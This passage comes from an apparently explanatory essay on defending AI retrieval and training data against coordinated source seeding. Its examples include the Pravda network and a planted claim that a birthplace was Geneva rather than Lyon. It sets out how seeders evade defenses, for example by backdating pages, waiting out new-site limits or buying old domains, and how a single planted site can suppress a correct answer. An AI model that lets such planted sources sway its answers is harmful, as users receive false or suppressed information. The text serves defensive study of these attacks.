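A program can prevent the first attack by comparing claims within a chain and keeping both versions when they differ. It can counter the second by requiring a direct link between two articles before merging them, since a page published later than both can't be the reason they agree. Requiring direct links will split some real chains, because their members have few of them. Both defenses work better if the program dates each page by when a crawler first saw it, which a seeder can't easily backdate. This requires a long crawl history, and if the crawler rarely visits a small site, the site's article may appear newer than a planted copy of it.

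### Limits on new sources, and when to abstain

Most of these evasions are easier if a seeder's new sites have influence immediately. A developer can therefore count all sites less than a year old as one site when they vote on a claim. Fifty new sites with an accuracy of 0.6 would then have 2.7 votes in total instead of 135, and the university archive would outvote them. In training data, a similar limit could reduce the influence of a domain whose page count suddenly grows, as the Pravda network's did in Common Crawl.

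The limit would penalize honest new sources. If two new local outlets with an accuracy of 0.6 separately confirm a birthplace, its probability should be 0.96, but under the limit it stays at 0.6. A developer could exempt outlets that people have checked, although checking takes work and small publishers may not know how to ask for it. The limit mainly delays a patient seeder, who can wait a year or buy an old domain.

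When the evidence remains doubtful, the system can decline to answer. This protects users from false claims, but it also lets a saboteur suppress a correct answer, which is easier than getting the system to give a false one. Suppose the system answers only when an answer's probability exceeds 0.8. The university archive alone gives Lyon a probability of 0.90. One planted site with an accuracy of 0.6 lowers this to 0.79, so the system stops giving the correct answer even though almost nothing supports the false one.

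It could instead present both answers with their sources, but this can make a planted claim look respectable. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers that cited Pravda sites without using them to support a false claim, and about a third of these presented the sites as part of a set of "conflicting reports". An answer that mentions both towns should therefore also state that Lyon comes from a university archive and Geneva from a single site with no established record.
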